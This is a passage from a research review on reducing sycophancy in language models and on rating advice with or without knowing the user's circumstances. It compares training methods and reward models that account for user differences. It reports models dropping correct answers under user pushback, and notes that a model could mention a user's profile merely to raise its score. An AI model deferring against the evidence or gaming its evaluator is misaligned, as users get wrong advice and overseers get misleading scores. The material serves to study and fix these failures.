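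An obvious fix is to make the target depend on whether the cue is right. Gupta and colleagues tried two versions with BCT. The simpler version uses the answer key to choose the target. It keeps the model's own answer where that is correct, substitutes the correct answer where the model was wrong and the cue was right, and drops the questions where both were wrong.

The other version assumes the user's suggestion is right with probability r and uses Bayes' rule to update the model's probabilities. Suppose the model gives options A to D probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the user suggests B. If r is 0.8, and a wrong suggestion is equally likely to be any of the incorrect options, the probability of B rises to 84%. If r is 0.5, it rises to 56%. The training target is an option drawn at random from the updated probabilities.

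Both versions mostly weakened BCT's effect on harmful and useful cues alike. On Gemma, ordinary BCT had reduced how often the model followed harmful cues by 30 points and useful cues by 38. The version with the answer key reduced these rates by 23 and 24 points, and the Bayesian version with r at 0.8 reduced them by 19 and 28. On Llama, neither version clearly reduced how often the model followed harmful cues. The one modest sign of progress came in the same-question test, where Gemma trained with the answer key still followed 21% of correct cues and 11% of wrong ones, compared with 6% and 5% under ordinary BCT.

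The difficulty may be that "I believe the answer is B" reads the same whether B is right or wrong, so the model can tell the two cases apart only by using its own knowledge of the subject. With the answer key, Gemma had just 144 examples in which it should switch to the answer the cue suggested, and several hundred in which it should keep its own.

BCT and RMCT were designed for models that reason in writing before they answer, which the models tested here did not do. The same-question comparison was also exploratory, though the researchers had predicted in writing that every method would make the models follow correct cues less often. The prediction held in every training run on both models. Larger models may behave similarly. Gupta and colleagues cite Tang and Khanna (2026), who trained two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models towards an equivalent target and found that the models agreed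 less with users who suggested the correct answer.

### The price of ignoring a correct suggestion

How much of this counts as a loss is debatable, because a bare suggestion gives no reasons. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that one should judge a change of answer by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be right. By that standard, a model that ignores an unsupported guess has done nothing wrong, even if the guess was correct.

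But a person's opinion is itself weak evidence, and its strength depends on how often such people are right. Some simple arithmetic shows what this implies. Suppose that a model would answer half of all questions correctly without help. Where it would have been wrong, it adopts a correct suggestion two times in three, and where it would have been right, it adopts a wrong suggestion one time in two. These rates are close to those of the original Gemma when the cue comes before the options. If users are right with probability u, their suggestions change the model's accuracy by

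½ · u · ⅔ − ½ · (1 − u) · ½

This is positive when u is above 3/7, or about 43%. If users are right 70% of the time, the suggestible model answers about 16 more questions per 100 correctly than a model that ignores every suggestion. If they are right 20% of the time, as in the training set, it answers 13 fewer correctly.

For a model that knows 90% of the answers, the threshold rises to about 87%, because a user has few mistakes to correct and many correct answers to spoil. Powell's closed-door policy has the same property. The threshold is probably higher in practice, since questions that are hard for the model tend to be hard for users too. A capable model may therefore lose little by ignoring users' guesses about general knowledge. This does not apply to facts about the user's own situation, or to suggestions that come with evidence.

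### Evidence compared with bare pushback

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested evidence directly. A model answers a question, the user replies, and the model answers again. The reply is either pushback, in which the user proposes a wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure, or a short note that supports the correct answer. Two rates summarize the results:

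yielding rate = correct answers that become wrong after pushback / all initially correct answers

updating rate = wrong answers that become correct after evidence / all initially wrong answers

A good model has a low yielding rate and a high updating rate, which measures how often it updates when the evidence warrants it. Ma and colleagues computed the updating rate twice, once with the text presented as a reference note and once with the same text presented as the user's own claim ("I think ..."). Before any training, all four models they tested (3 to 8 billion parameters) updated less often on average when the evidence came from the user.

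The researchers then trained each model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of better and worse replies. One training set had examples in which the model should keep a correct answer under pushback. As in consistency training, the target was the answer the model gave before the user objected, but here that answer was always correct. A joint training set added examples in which the model should change a wrong answer after reading evidence. The table shows the changes for Llama-3.1-8B in percentage points.

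| Questions | Training | Yielding | Updating, reference note | Updating, user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Resist only | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
| | Joint | −20.8 | +11.9 | +11.9 |
| PopQA (little-known people and things) | Resist only | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| | Joint | −46.9 | +13.5 | +20.1 |
| EX-FEVER (true-or-false claims) | Resist only | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
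| | Joint | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |
| AQuA (mathematical word problems) | Resist only | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |
| | Joint | +11.1 | +7.3 | −0.2 |

On EX-FEVER, training the model only to resist pushback reduced yielding by 33 points but also reduced warranted updating by about 50. A test that used only pushback would have shown the gain but not the loss. On PopQA, the same kind of training reduced yielding even further and made the model more responsive to evidence, so the trade-off is common but not inevitable.

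The format of the questions may be part of the reason. On a true-or-false claim, correcting a mistake and caving in to pressure both mean switching to the only other answer, whereas a note about a little-known person usually contains a name that the model can copy. Ma and colleagues offer an explanation based on the models' internals. They found that the components that contribute most to yielding overlap with those that contribute most to updating far more than chance would produce. For Llama-3.1-8B, the top 5,000 neurons for each behaviour overlapped by 43% on PopQA and 44% on TruthfulQA, where resistance training did little or no harm, and by 66% on AQuA and 71% on EX-FEVER, where it did a lot. The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on four datasets.

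Resistance training reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of four models and four question sets, but in 9 of those 12 at least one updating rate also fell. Joint training improved all three measures in 9 of the 16 combinations. For Llama-3.1-8B on EX-FEVER, joint training kept most of the reduction in yielding and eliminated the loss of updating. It worked worst for Qwen3-8B, which had yielded only 17% of the time before training. After joint training, that model yielded more often on three of the four question sets.

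The updating rate doesn't fully measure good judgment, because every note in the experiment supported the correct answer. A model that accepted anything resembling a reference note would score perfectly. Ma and colleagues acknowledge leaving out false and conflicting evidence. Since BCT affected how the model responded to bad arguments, a fuller test would pair each sound note with an unsound one of similar length and tone.

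### Firmness and stubbornness in larger models

Most of these results come from models far smaller than the ones people use every day. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad ran a related test on four commercial models from 2026, again with multiple-choice questions. They added an assertion to each question, attributed either to the user or to a source they described as trustworthy, such as an expert, a textbook or the result of a lookup tool. The assertion was wrong on half of the questions, which the model had first answered correctly, and right on the other half, which the model had first answered incorrectly.

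Ideally, a model would give little weight to a user's bare opinion and a lot to a credible source. Neither of two Anthropic models did this. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's assertion 21% of the time, and 27% when it came from the trustworthy source. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%. An ordinary sycophancy test would rank Opus 5 far ahead, but better credentials raised its adoption rate by only 6 points, compared with 20 for Sonnet 5.

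These percentages pool correct and incorrect assertions, so they do not show how many good corrections Opus 5 refused, and some of its refusals avoided errors. The two models may also differ in how confident they were in their first answers, and a confident model is harder to sway, whoever is speaking. To control for this, the researchers kept the model fixed and added instructions that warned it against deferring to the user. The instructions did not mention other sources, but they lowered adoption from trustworthy sources as well as from the user, and the two drops were closely correlated (0.87 across the commercial models).

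In another experiment, some prompts said that the user would see the answer, and others said that only an independent grader of facts would. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both cases. This suggests that the deference, at least at the moment of answering, comes mostly from treating the user's claims as information rather than from trying to please the reader. Training on approval, as in the GPT-4o episode, could still have helped create the habit.

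The researchers also looked for shared machinery, using two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They collected 512 examples per model in which it gave in to a user's unsupported claim or doubt. For each weight w, one of the billions of adjustable numbers in the model, they estimated how much setting it to zero would raise the loss ℓ on the sycophantic reply, and so make that reply less likely:

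predicted change in loss ≈ −w · ∂ℓ/∂w

The researchers excluded the weights that mattered most for ordinary factual answers and instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring of the rest to zero, about one weight in ten million. Sycophancy fell, even on new questions and under kinds of pressure not used in the selection, while performance on general tasks hardly changed. The models also became less responsive to credible sources, even when the source would have corrected a mistake, although the researchers had not used any examples of credible sources to choose the weights.

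When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same as before. Repeating the original selection with new sycophancy examples reproduced 70% to 85% of them. The two behaviours therefore share some weights, but many seem to be separate, so a remedy may be able to target sycophancy selectively.

### Teaching a model when to accept

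One approach is to train the model's reasoning. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called SMART, which explores many possible chains of reasoning for a question and scores each step by how much it reduces the model's uncertainty about the correct answer. Reinforcement learning then rewards useful steps as well as correct final answers.

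The researchers checked for over-correction with 1,000 questions that the models had first answered wrongly. The user tentatively offered the correct answer, and they counted how often the model accepted it.

| Method | LLaMA2-7B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to think step by step, no training | 75.2% | 60.9% | 73.3% |
| Fine-tuning to disagree with wrong users | 35.2% | 27.4% | 46.7% |
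| Reinforcement learning on final answers only | 47.8% | 35.9% | 50.2% |
| SMART | 72.1% | 64.8% | 79.6% |

Models fine-tuned to disagree with mistaken users rejected most valid corrections. There is no figure for the original models without a special prompt, but the first row is a reasonable stand-in and suggests that the fine-tuning lowered acceptance by 27 to 40 points. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer was not much better. Models trained with SMART accepted about as many corrections as the untrained models, and they also resisted false claims better. When users asserted something false, the original Mistral-7B answered correctly 8% of the time. The fine-tuning raised this to 24% and SMART to 43%. These models are small and fairly old, and a correction without a reason is closer to a lucky cue than to evidence, but the result does show one remedy doing well on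 both valid corrections and false claims.

A more direct approach is to train the model on both persuasion it should resist and persuasion it should accept. Gupta and colleagues report that *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2025) found that training a model only to resist persuasion makes it worse at accepting useful persuasion, while preference optimization can teach it when to accept. On this view, the losses described so far come from one-sided training data, not from resistance itself.

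The joint training by Ma and colleagues supports much of this reply. Adding examples of good updating repaired the damage on EX-FEVER, and all three measures improved in more than half of the combinations. But at least one measure got worse in seven combinations, even though the training optimized for both goals. Balanced data seems to be necessary in many cases but not sufficient.

The training method is one possible reason balanced training succeeded there when the correctness-based targets for BCT failed. Gupta and colleagues cite a benchmark by Yang and Yeung (2026) in which preference optimization taught the distinction and supervised training on the same targets did not. Ma and colleagues did not find this contrast. When they dropped the worse reply from each pair and trained the model to imitate the better one, all three measures again improved in 9 of 16 combinations.

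The input may matter more than the training objective. A reference note looks different from a bare objection and contains something to check, so a model can learn to treat them differently, whereas a correct guess and a wrong guess differ only in the letter they name. Even with guesses, the objective makes some difference. Gupta and colleagues point to Wang and colleagues (2026), who used cues that were right half the time and always rewarded the correct answer, so agreeing with a correct cue was never penalized. Wang and colleagues' models kept their performance when the cue was right.

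These balanced methods all require labeling each example by whether the model should have changed its answer, so they are as hard to extend to personal and moral advice as the penalty for agreeing with false beliefs.

Consistency training needs no such label, but the developer still has to decide which words count as the cue. If the developer cut the whole sentence from the back-pain message instead of only the false claim, the model would learn to recommend painkillers as if the user had never mentioned the kidney disease.

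## Scoring advice without knowing who asked

An evaluator usually sees a question and an answer, but not the person who asked. A rater doesn't know whether "How can I lose weight without a gym?" came from a healthy adult or from a teenager recovering from anorexia. This has the same effect as blinding, though developers may not intend it as a defence against influence. The evaluator misses any relevant facts that the user didn't put in the message.

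Two recent studies estimate how much those facts matter by scoring the same answers twice, with and without information about the user.

### The same answer for different people

For *Safe for Whom?* (2025), Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues wrote 48 questions about health and personal finance, modelled on Reddit posts. The questions contained no personal details. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered them.

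People who reported professional experience in healthcare or financial advice then invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. Each profile covered 14 facts, including age, income, debt, family, health and education. The most vulnerable clients had several problems at once, such as little money, a chronic illness and few people to turn to.

The evaluator, OpenAI's language model o3, rated the likelihood of harm, the severity of that harm and the quality of the answer's safeguards, each from 1 to 7. It then combined these ratings into an overall safety score, on which 5 means safe, 3 somewhat unsafe and 1 highly dangerous. In the context-blind condition, it judged how safe the answer was for anyone who might ask the question. In the context-aware condition, it also read a person's profile and judged how safe the answer was for that person. The table shows the average scores. Each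 row covers a single set of answers, so only the evaluator's information differs between columns.

| Questions and answering model | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, GPT-5 | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| Finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| Finance, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
| Health, GPT-5 | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
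| Health, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |
| Health, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |

For the most vulnerable clients, the score fell from roughly 5 to roughly 3. One published case pairs the weight-loss question with a 17-year-old who had recently regained weight after anorexia. The answer recommended eating a little less, weighing oneself once or twice a week and measuring one's waist every fortnight. This is reasonable advice for most people, but such tracking can trigger a relapse in someone with this history. The answer told people with a history of disordered eating to check with a professional, but only in its last line.

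The other published case is less convincing. A gig worker with $3,500 of credit-card debt and no savings asks what to do with a small inheritance. Kempermann and colleagues object that the answer recommends a savings account paying about 4% when the card charges over 20%. But the answer suggested keeping the money there only while the user decided, and then recommended paying off expensive debt. At those rates, leaving the debt unpaid for a month costs about $47. A drop of two or three points seems harsh for that, although the researchers also worry that talk of Treasury bills and retirement accounts would overwhelm this user.

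### What users say about themselves

Real users often mention something about their situation, so the researchers tested whether this closes the gap. They added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question and had the models answer again. They added the facts either in the order professionals ranked them for relevance to safe advice or in the order ordinary users said they would be likely to mention them. The choice of order made no significant difference, because the two top-five lists shared an average of 4.5 facts for health and 3.75 for finance.

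Disclosure helped the most vulnerable users, whose scores rose from about 3 to nearly 4. With five facts disclosed, the gap between the two kinds of scoring fell from about 1.8 points to between 0.7 and 0.9 in finance, and from just over 2 points to between 1.3 and 1.4 in health. Kempermann and colleagues conclude that the evaluator needs the full profile even when users describe themselves realistically.

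The remaining gap could have other causes. The context-aware instructions allow the judge to score answers to highly vulnerable users one point lower than the general rules suggest. A judge that always did so would leave a one-point gap however well the answer suited the user. The reported gaps also seem to be averages of absolute differences, so random variation in the judge's scores would be enough to produce a gap. For GPT-5's finance answers to medium-vulnerability clients, the average scores in the first study differed by only 0.14, yet the reported gap was 0.46. Five facts may therefore have been nearly enough in finance. The health gap is harder to explain this way.

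More information about the person asking does seem to help the model that writes the answer. In *CASTLE* (2026), a test of advice to students, safety scores were lowest when the answering model knew nothing about the student, higher when the question contained hints, and highest when the model had a full profile.

### Health conversations from four countries

*Safe for Whom?* used fictional clients. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, applied nearly the same scoring to real conversations. They paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete chat histories, which contained 15,555 conversations about health.

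To build the profiles, a small language model read the user's side of each conversation and extracted lasting traits that might matter for health, such as a chronic illness, an occupation or recurring family conflict. It left out names and one-off events. The profile for each conversation combined the traits extracted from that user's earlier ones, so it contained only information ChatGPT could in principle have had access to by then.

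Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored the answers, first without the profile and then with it. Both times, the researchers also gave it up to five recent exchanges from the same conversation, so even without the profile it had access to what the user had just disclosed. They assigned each conversation the score of its worst answer and called it high-risk if that score was 3 or lower.

Without user profiles, the judge rated between 21% and 26% of health conversations high-risk, depending on the country. The researchers could repeat the scoring with profiles only where a user's earlier conversations had revealed something relevant, which left 5,657 conversations from 427 users. The judge had already rated these conversations riskier than average without profiles.

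| Country | Conversations with a profile | High-risk without profile | High-risk with profile | Share of low-risk conversations that became high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,834 | 29.3% | 44.4% | 25.2% |
| Brazil | 2,772 | 26.1% | 42.7% | 26.0% |
| Nigeria | 566 | 38.3% | 51.8% | 26.1% |
| Pakistan | 485 | 36.5% | 51.1% | 26.3% |

The high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. But between 5.6% and 9.9% of the conversations initially rated high-risk became low-risk, typically because the profile showed that the user did not face the danger the judge had assumed.

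The high-risk share rose most for advice on fitness and lifestyle, by 26 to 30 points in every country, to between 55% and 68%. It rose much less for questions about symptoms and existing conditions, which had looked the riskiest without profiles. People who ask such questions presumably tend to state the relevant medical facts, whereas someone who wants an exercise plan may not think to mention an old operation.

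That is roughly what happened in one conversation from India. The user wanted to tone their muscles, and ChatGPT recommended heavy compound exercises, which work several muscle groups at once. Without a profile of the user, the judge identified only a minor risk of injury from poor form and gave the answer a 6. Under the scoring rules, an answer generally gets a 6 or 7 if harm is unlikely and mild and the safeguards are good.

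The profile added the user's history of small intestine surgery. The judge now warned that heavy lifting and core exercises could cause a severe hernia at the surgical scar or an internal tear. Under the rules, an answer likely to cause serious harm gets a 1 or 2, and this conversation's score fell to 1.

Whether the lower score is right depends on when the operation took place, which the published summary does not mention. Doctors commonly restrict lifting for some weeks after abdominal surgery, and many patients later return to it. The 6 was badly wrong if the operation was last month, but if it was ten years ago, the 1 is probably far too low, although a good answer might still ask about the surgery. A profile made of lasting traits can easily leave out a date like this. Even the judge's instructions include a warning that the extracted phrases may be contradictory or inaccurate.

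### How far to trust the lower scores

Neither study checked its context-aware scores against the judgment of doctors or financial advisers. In the ChatGPT study, one author read 128 high-risk conversations and found a specific failing in each, but the judge had flagged these without being given user profiles. That check therefore does not cover the conversations that the judge rated high-risk only when it was given a profile.

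The instructions also encourage lower scores. The judge in the ChatGPT study must consider whether the user's age, habits, health, family or finances create additional risks, and may deduct a point for high vulnerability. Kempermann and colleagues go further and give a middling rating to generic safeguards that overlook the user's particular vulnerabilities. The models in their first study knew nothing about the user, so they could offer little besides generic safeguards.

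Several results suggest that the optional one-point deduction does not fully explain the lower scores. The average fall for highly vulnerable clients was about two points. In the ChatGPT study, about 200 of the 1,757 conversations that scored the maximum of 7 without a profile scored 3 or lower with one.

Random variation in the judge's scores does not explain the pattern either. If the second scoring had differed from the first only by noise, about as many conversations would have become low-risk as high-risk. Instead, about 18 of every 100 became high-risk and about 3 became low-risk.

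Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also examined the three component scores, to which the one-point deduction does not apply. The wording of these scales was identical in both conditions. With the profile, the score for likelihood of harm rose by 0.55 to 0.73 points and the score for severity by 0.32 to 0.39, while the score for safeguards fell by 0.39 to 0.49. The researchers take this as evidence that the judge reassessed the answers. The deduction cannot explain everything, but a judge that has just listed a user's problems might give more pessimistic scores on all three scales.

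A better test would score each answer again with a different user's profile. If the judge also gave the exercise advice a 1 when the profile described asthma and debt, with no history of surgery, it would be reacting to hardship in general, and the lower score would be weak evidence about this advice. If the score fell only when the profile mentioned the operation, the judge would be using the information properly. Neither study includes this comparison. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) describes a related test. The researchers explain unfamiliar terms in a request without changing the correct verdict, then count how often the judge changes its verdict.

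Such a test matters because, besides illnesses, the profiles can include facts that could bias the judge, such as ethnicity and religion. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025), who found that language models changed their medical recommendations according to the patient's identity even when the clinical facts were the same. A developer could show the evaluator the user's operations and medicines but withhold details about identity, at least where they are irrelevant to the question.

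### Whether context changes which answer wins

Even an accurate drop in the score may make no difference to training. If a profile lowers the scores of two competing answers by two points each, the same answer still scores higher.

GPT-5 scores highest in every column of the first table, followed by Gemini and then Claude, for both finance and health. On average, the profiles changed how safe the advice looked but not how the models ranked. These averages could hide reversals on individual questions. The three models may also have made similar mistakes, since none of them knew who was asking, and an answer written for the vulnerable client might well have scored higher than all three.

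An earlier study, *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024), directly compared pairs of answers. It used 1,881 questions that leave out something important, such as "Is coffee good for you?" Language models supplied the missing context as follow-up questions and answers, for example that the user has high blood pressure. Other models and human raters then chose between two models' answers to each question. The human raters judged 100 questions per pair of models. The table shows the percentage of questions each model in a pair won; the rest were ties.

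| Models compared | Judges | No context | Context for judges only | Context for judges and answering models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / Gemini-1.5-Flash | Models | 39 / 53 | 54 / 46 | 68 / 32 |
| | People | 40 / 49 | 41 / 51 | 53 / 33 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet / Llama-3.1-405B | Models | 47 / 47 | 45 / 55 | 75 / 24 |
| | People | 59 / 38 | 46 / 36 | 56 / 24 |
| Gemma-2-27B / Jamba-1.5-Large | Models | 55 / 39 | 47 / 53 | 64 / 36 |
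| | People | 39 / 54 | 37 / 50 | 49 / 34 |

The middle results column is the most relevant to blinding because it shows what happened when only the judges were given context. The model judges changed their overall winner in two of the three pairs and went from a near tie to a clear preference in the other. The human raters kept the same overall winner in all three pairs. They changed it in two pairs when the answering models had the context too, but in that condition the answers were also different.

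Context also made the judges agree more often. When only the judges had it, agreement rose by 8 to 11 percentage points among the models and by 3 to 5 among people. Both groups also cited style less often as a reason for their choices. But greater agreement need not mean greater accuracy. The context amounted to a list of requirements, and the human raters had to mark which ones each answer met before choosing. Much of the context also concerned taste, such as tone or length, so the reversals do not show how often a safety-relevant fact changes which answer is better.

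### Who needs the profile during training

The effect on training also depends on whether the answering model can see the profile. Suppose 2 in 100 people who ask how to lose weight have had an eating disorder. The standard answer is worth 1 to them and 6 to everyone else, while a more cautious answer is worth 6 to them and 5 to everyone else.

An evaluator that knows these proportions but not the person would score the standard answer at 5.90 and the cautious one at 5.02. Training on these scores favours the standard answer for everybody, and would do so as long as fewer than one asker in six had a history of eating disorders. The evaluator is unbiased in this example and makes the best possible judgment for an unknown person.

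Now suppose the evaluator sees the profile but the model does not. The standard answer scores 1 for people with a history of eating disorders and 6 for everyone else, but the model receives the same message from all of them. If it has to choose one of the two answers, its best choice is the one with the higher average, which is still the standard one. If the model sees the profile as well, it can learn to give everyone an answer that scores 6. This raises the average only from 5.90 to 6, but it raises the score for people with a history of eating disorders from 1 to 6. A model that cannot see the profile could achieve much the same by first asking about the person's history, if the evaluator rewards the question.

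The first study by Kempermann and colleagues therefore measures a danger to users that giving the evaluator more information would not remove by itself. The ChatGPT histories are closer to the case where the evaluator's lack of context matters, because an assistant with memory may have a record of a user's operation that the evaluator does not have. If the assistant advised against heavy lifting because of the operation, an evaluator without that record would see no reason for the caution and might prefer the standard exercise plan.

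No one seems to have published an experiment that compares an advice model trained on context-aware scores with the same model trained on context-blind scores. All the evidence on health and financial advice comes from evaluating models that were already trained, so the claim that context-blind scoring does harm in training is still an inference.

The nearest experiment concerns films and games. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCRS*, trained models to make recommendations to people with particular sensitivities, such as a phobia of needles or a wish to avoid gore. A database of content warnings and parental guides determined which films were unsuitable for each person. During reinforcement learning, an unsuitable film in position k on the list received a penalty:

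safety reward = −1 / log₂(k + 1)

The penalty is 1 for the first film, about 0.63 for the second and about 0.29 for the tenth, because users are more likely to notice films near the top. Before training, 22% of the films in Llama-3.1-8B's top five were unsuitable. Supervised training on lists without the unsuitable films reduced this to 2.2%, and reinforcement learning reduced it further to 1.2%. The model also recommended more of the films that people on Reddit had suggested in the original conversations.

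A reward that depends on the user can therefore improve safety without making the recommendations less relevant, although most of the gain came before the reward was used. Hao and colleagues did not train a version whose reward ignored the user's sensitivities, so their results do not measure an information cost. Looking up a content warning is also much easier than judging medical advice. *MedGuardBench* (2026) is closer in subject because it uses patient profiles and a rule-based reward for medication safety, but it trains the model that checks for risks, not the one that gives advice.

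Showing the profile to the evaluator would also give the model a new way to influence its score, because merely mentioning the profile could raise it. The scoring instructions in *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deduct up to five points from answers with many irrelevant references to the user's persona. In the exercise example, a model might write "given your surgery" and then recommend the same heavy lifting, so the evaluator would have to check whether the surgery had changed the advice. A profile can also make the answering model more agreeable.

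## One reward model for users who want different things

Developers usually fit a reward model to the pooled choices of many people, without information about who made each choice. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives an example of the consequence. If one user prefers a formal answer and another a casual one, both answers get about the same score, which satisfies neither user.

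Pooling is thus another form of blinding, though usually an unintended one. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call the missing information "hidden context". The term covers anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, including the rater's identity, circumstances and lapses of judgment, and the instructions the rater followed.

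### How anonymous votes add up

Their main theorem applies to the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit when data are unlimited, every pair of answers comes up equally often, and the reward model can give each answer any score. Under those conditions, the fitted scores rank answers by their Borda count, a quantity from the theory of voting:

Borda count of A = P(A preferred to another answer), averaged over the other answers

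The theorem follows from a property of the best fit. For every answer a, the errors over all its pairings with other answers b cancel out:

sum over b of [predicted P(a beats b) − observed P(a beats b)] = 0

The fit therefore matches each answer's total share of wins, but not necessarily the result of each pairing. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted wins, so the answers that won most often get the highest scores.

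Suppose 60% of users rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each answer wins.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

Most users prefer A to B, but the reward model scores B about 0.3 higher, so it predicts that A beats B only 42% of the time. B scores higher because it wins every comparison with C, an answer that nobody ranks first. If the developer had left C out of the comparisons, A would have scored highest, so the result depends partly on which answers the developer happened to sample.

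B is a defensible compromise because it gives 40% of users their first choice and the rest their second, while A would give 40% their last choice. But the compromise is necessary only because the reward model cannot distinguish the two groups. A reward model that receives the user's type as input can score A highest for the first group and B highest for the second. As with the health profiles, the answering model must also receive the user's type for everyone to get their first choice.

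Comparisons also omit how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American high-school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for students from low-income families. If mentioning the grant is worth −1 to 80% of users and +20 to the other 20%, the average benefit is +3.2, but an answer that mentions it loses 80% of its comparisons. Training then removes information that some students need to see how they can afford college.

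Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They also show that scores fitted to pooled comparisons generally do rank answers by average benefit when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, independently of the others. Random carelessness among raters may therefore do little damage, but an answer that one group needs and another dislikes can be ranked too high or too low.

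Anonymous pooling can also give raters a reason to misstate their preferences, a known weakness of the Borda count. If the 60% who like A best falsely rank B last, B's average falls to 0.4 and C's rises to 0.5, so A wins with 0.6. This is lobbying by the raters, and it works because the reward model doesn't distinguish between groups of raters. A model that scored answers separately for each group would remove most of the incentive, because the majority would get A without lying about B.

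### Detecting hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a way to detect hidden context without knowing what it is. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In one version, that range is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the model predicts choices as follows:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

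Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the standardized gap between the means into a probability. An answer that often beats strong rivals but also often loses to weak ones does not fit any single score well, so the fit gives it a large σ. For a whole dataset, the researchers calculate

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average of σ²)

The closer r² is to 1, the more of the variation in the answers' value to raters comes from the answers themselves rather than from hidden context.

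They tested this on HH-RLHF, where raters chose the more helpful answer in one half of the data and the more harmless answer in the other. The value of r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness half and 0.77 for the harmlessness half. It dropped to 0.53 when the researchers combined the halves without labeling which comparisons came from which, and this drop revealed the mixture.

The ranges can also make a reward model more cautious. The researchers tested this with jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a model into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. Another version of their method did so for 32% when answers were ranked by mean score, but for 13% when they were ranked by the bottom percentile of each range. On harmless topics, this version predicted which answer people found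 more helpful with 66% accuracy, against 68% for the ordinary model.

A large σ shows that raters disagree about an answer, but not which raters want it, so this method cannot give each group in the example its first choice. A low r² can also come from raters who choose inconsistently, since their errors count as hidden context too. In that case, knowing who the user is would not help much.

### Reward models that know the user

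A user-conditioned reward model takes information about the user as an input, so its score is r(message, answer, user). This information can take several forms.

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes variational preference learning, which uses a learned variable, z. A user first chooses between answers in several pairs. An encoder, a network that summarizes these choices, produces a normal distribution over z, which is a short list of numbers. During training, the reward model draws a value of z from this distribution and learns to predict the user's other choices from z and the answers. During evaluation, it uses the mean instead of a random draw. Nobody specifies what the numbers in z stand for, and the method needs no demographic data.

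SynthesizeMe uses a profile written in words. A language model proposes explanations for a user's past choices, checks them against further choices by the same user, and condenses the successful ones into a description. The judge's prompt contains this description along with the most informative past choices. A developer or the user can read and correct this profile, which is much harder with a list of numbers.

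A reward model can also work from past choices without summarizing them first. *P-GenRM* (2026) describes one such method, which adds a separate module that learns to predict a person's next preference from a few examples. *EpiPersona* (2026) describes another, which retrieves relevant parts of the user's history when the model writes a personalized answer.

A developer may not need to train a separate language model for each user. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) lists options that take fewer resources, such as keeping a small set of weights for each user, or generating several answers with one shared model and using the user's reward model to select one. The second option requires no further training of the language model, but it works only if at least one of the answers is good.

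Published gains suggest that the extra information is useful. *P-GenRM* reports that SynthesizeMe's prompts help both reward models and language-model judges match individual preferences without fine-tuning. However, *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that variational preference learning can end up ignoring z, which leaves a single reward model that overlooks minority preferences. The paper's alternative, which uses the structure of preference pairs, consistently reduced this collapse.

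*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) analyzes a setting in which users share a set of relevant features but weigh them differently. In that setting, a learner can identify the best answer for each user only if the users it observes differ in ways that reveal the features that matter. For instance, a learner would find out little from data on people who all want brief answers about how to serve someone who wants detail.

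Past choices may also be a poor guide to what people want in new situations. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) criticizes many methods for assuming that people already know what they want in an unfamiliar context. It instead builds a reward model for each person through guided dialogue.

### When users reward agreement

A reward model that predicts a user's choices well will also predict when the user favors unwarranted agreement. In a pooled model, other people's votes dilute the user's tendency to do this, but a personal reward model preserves it.

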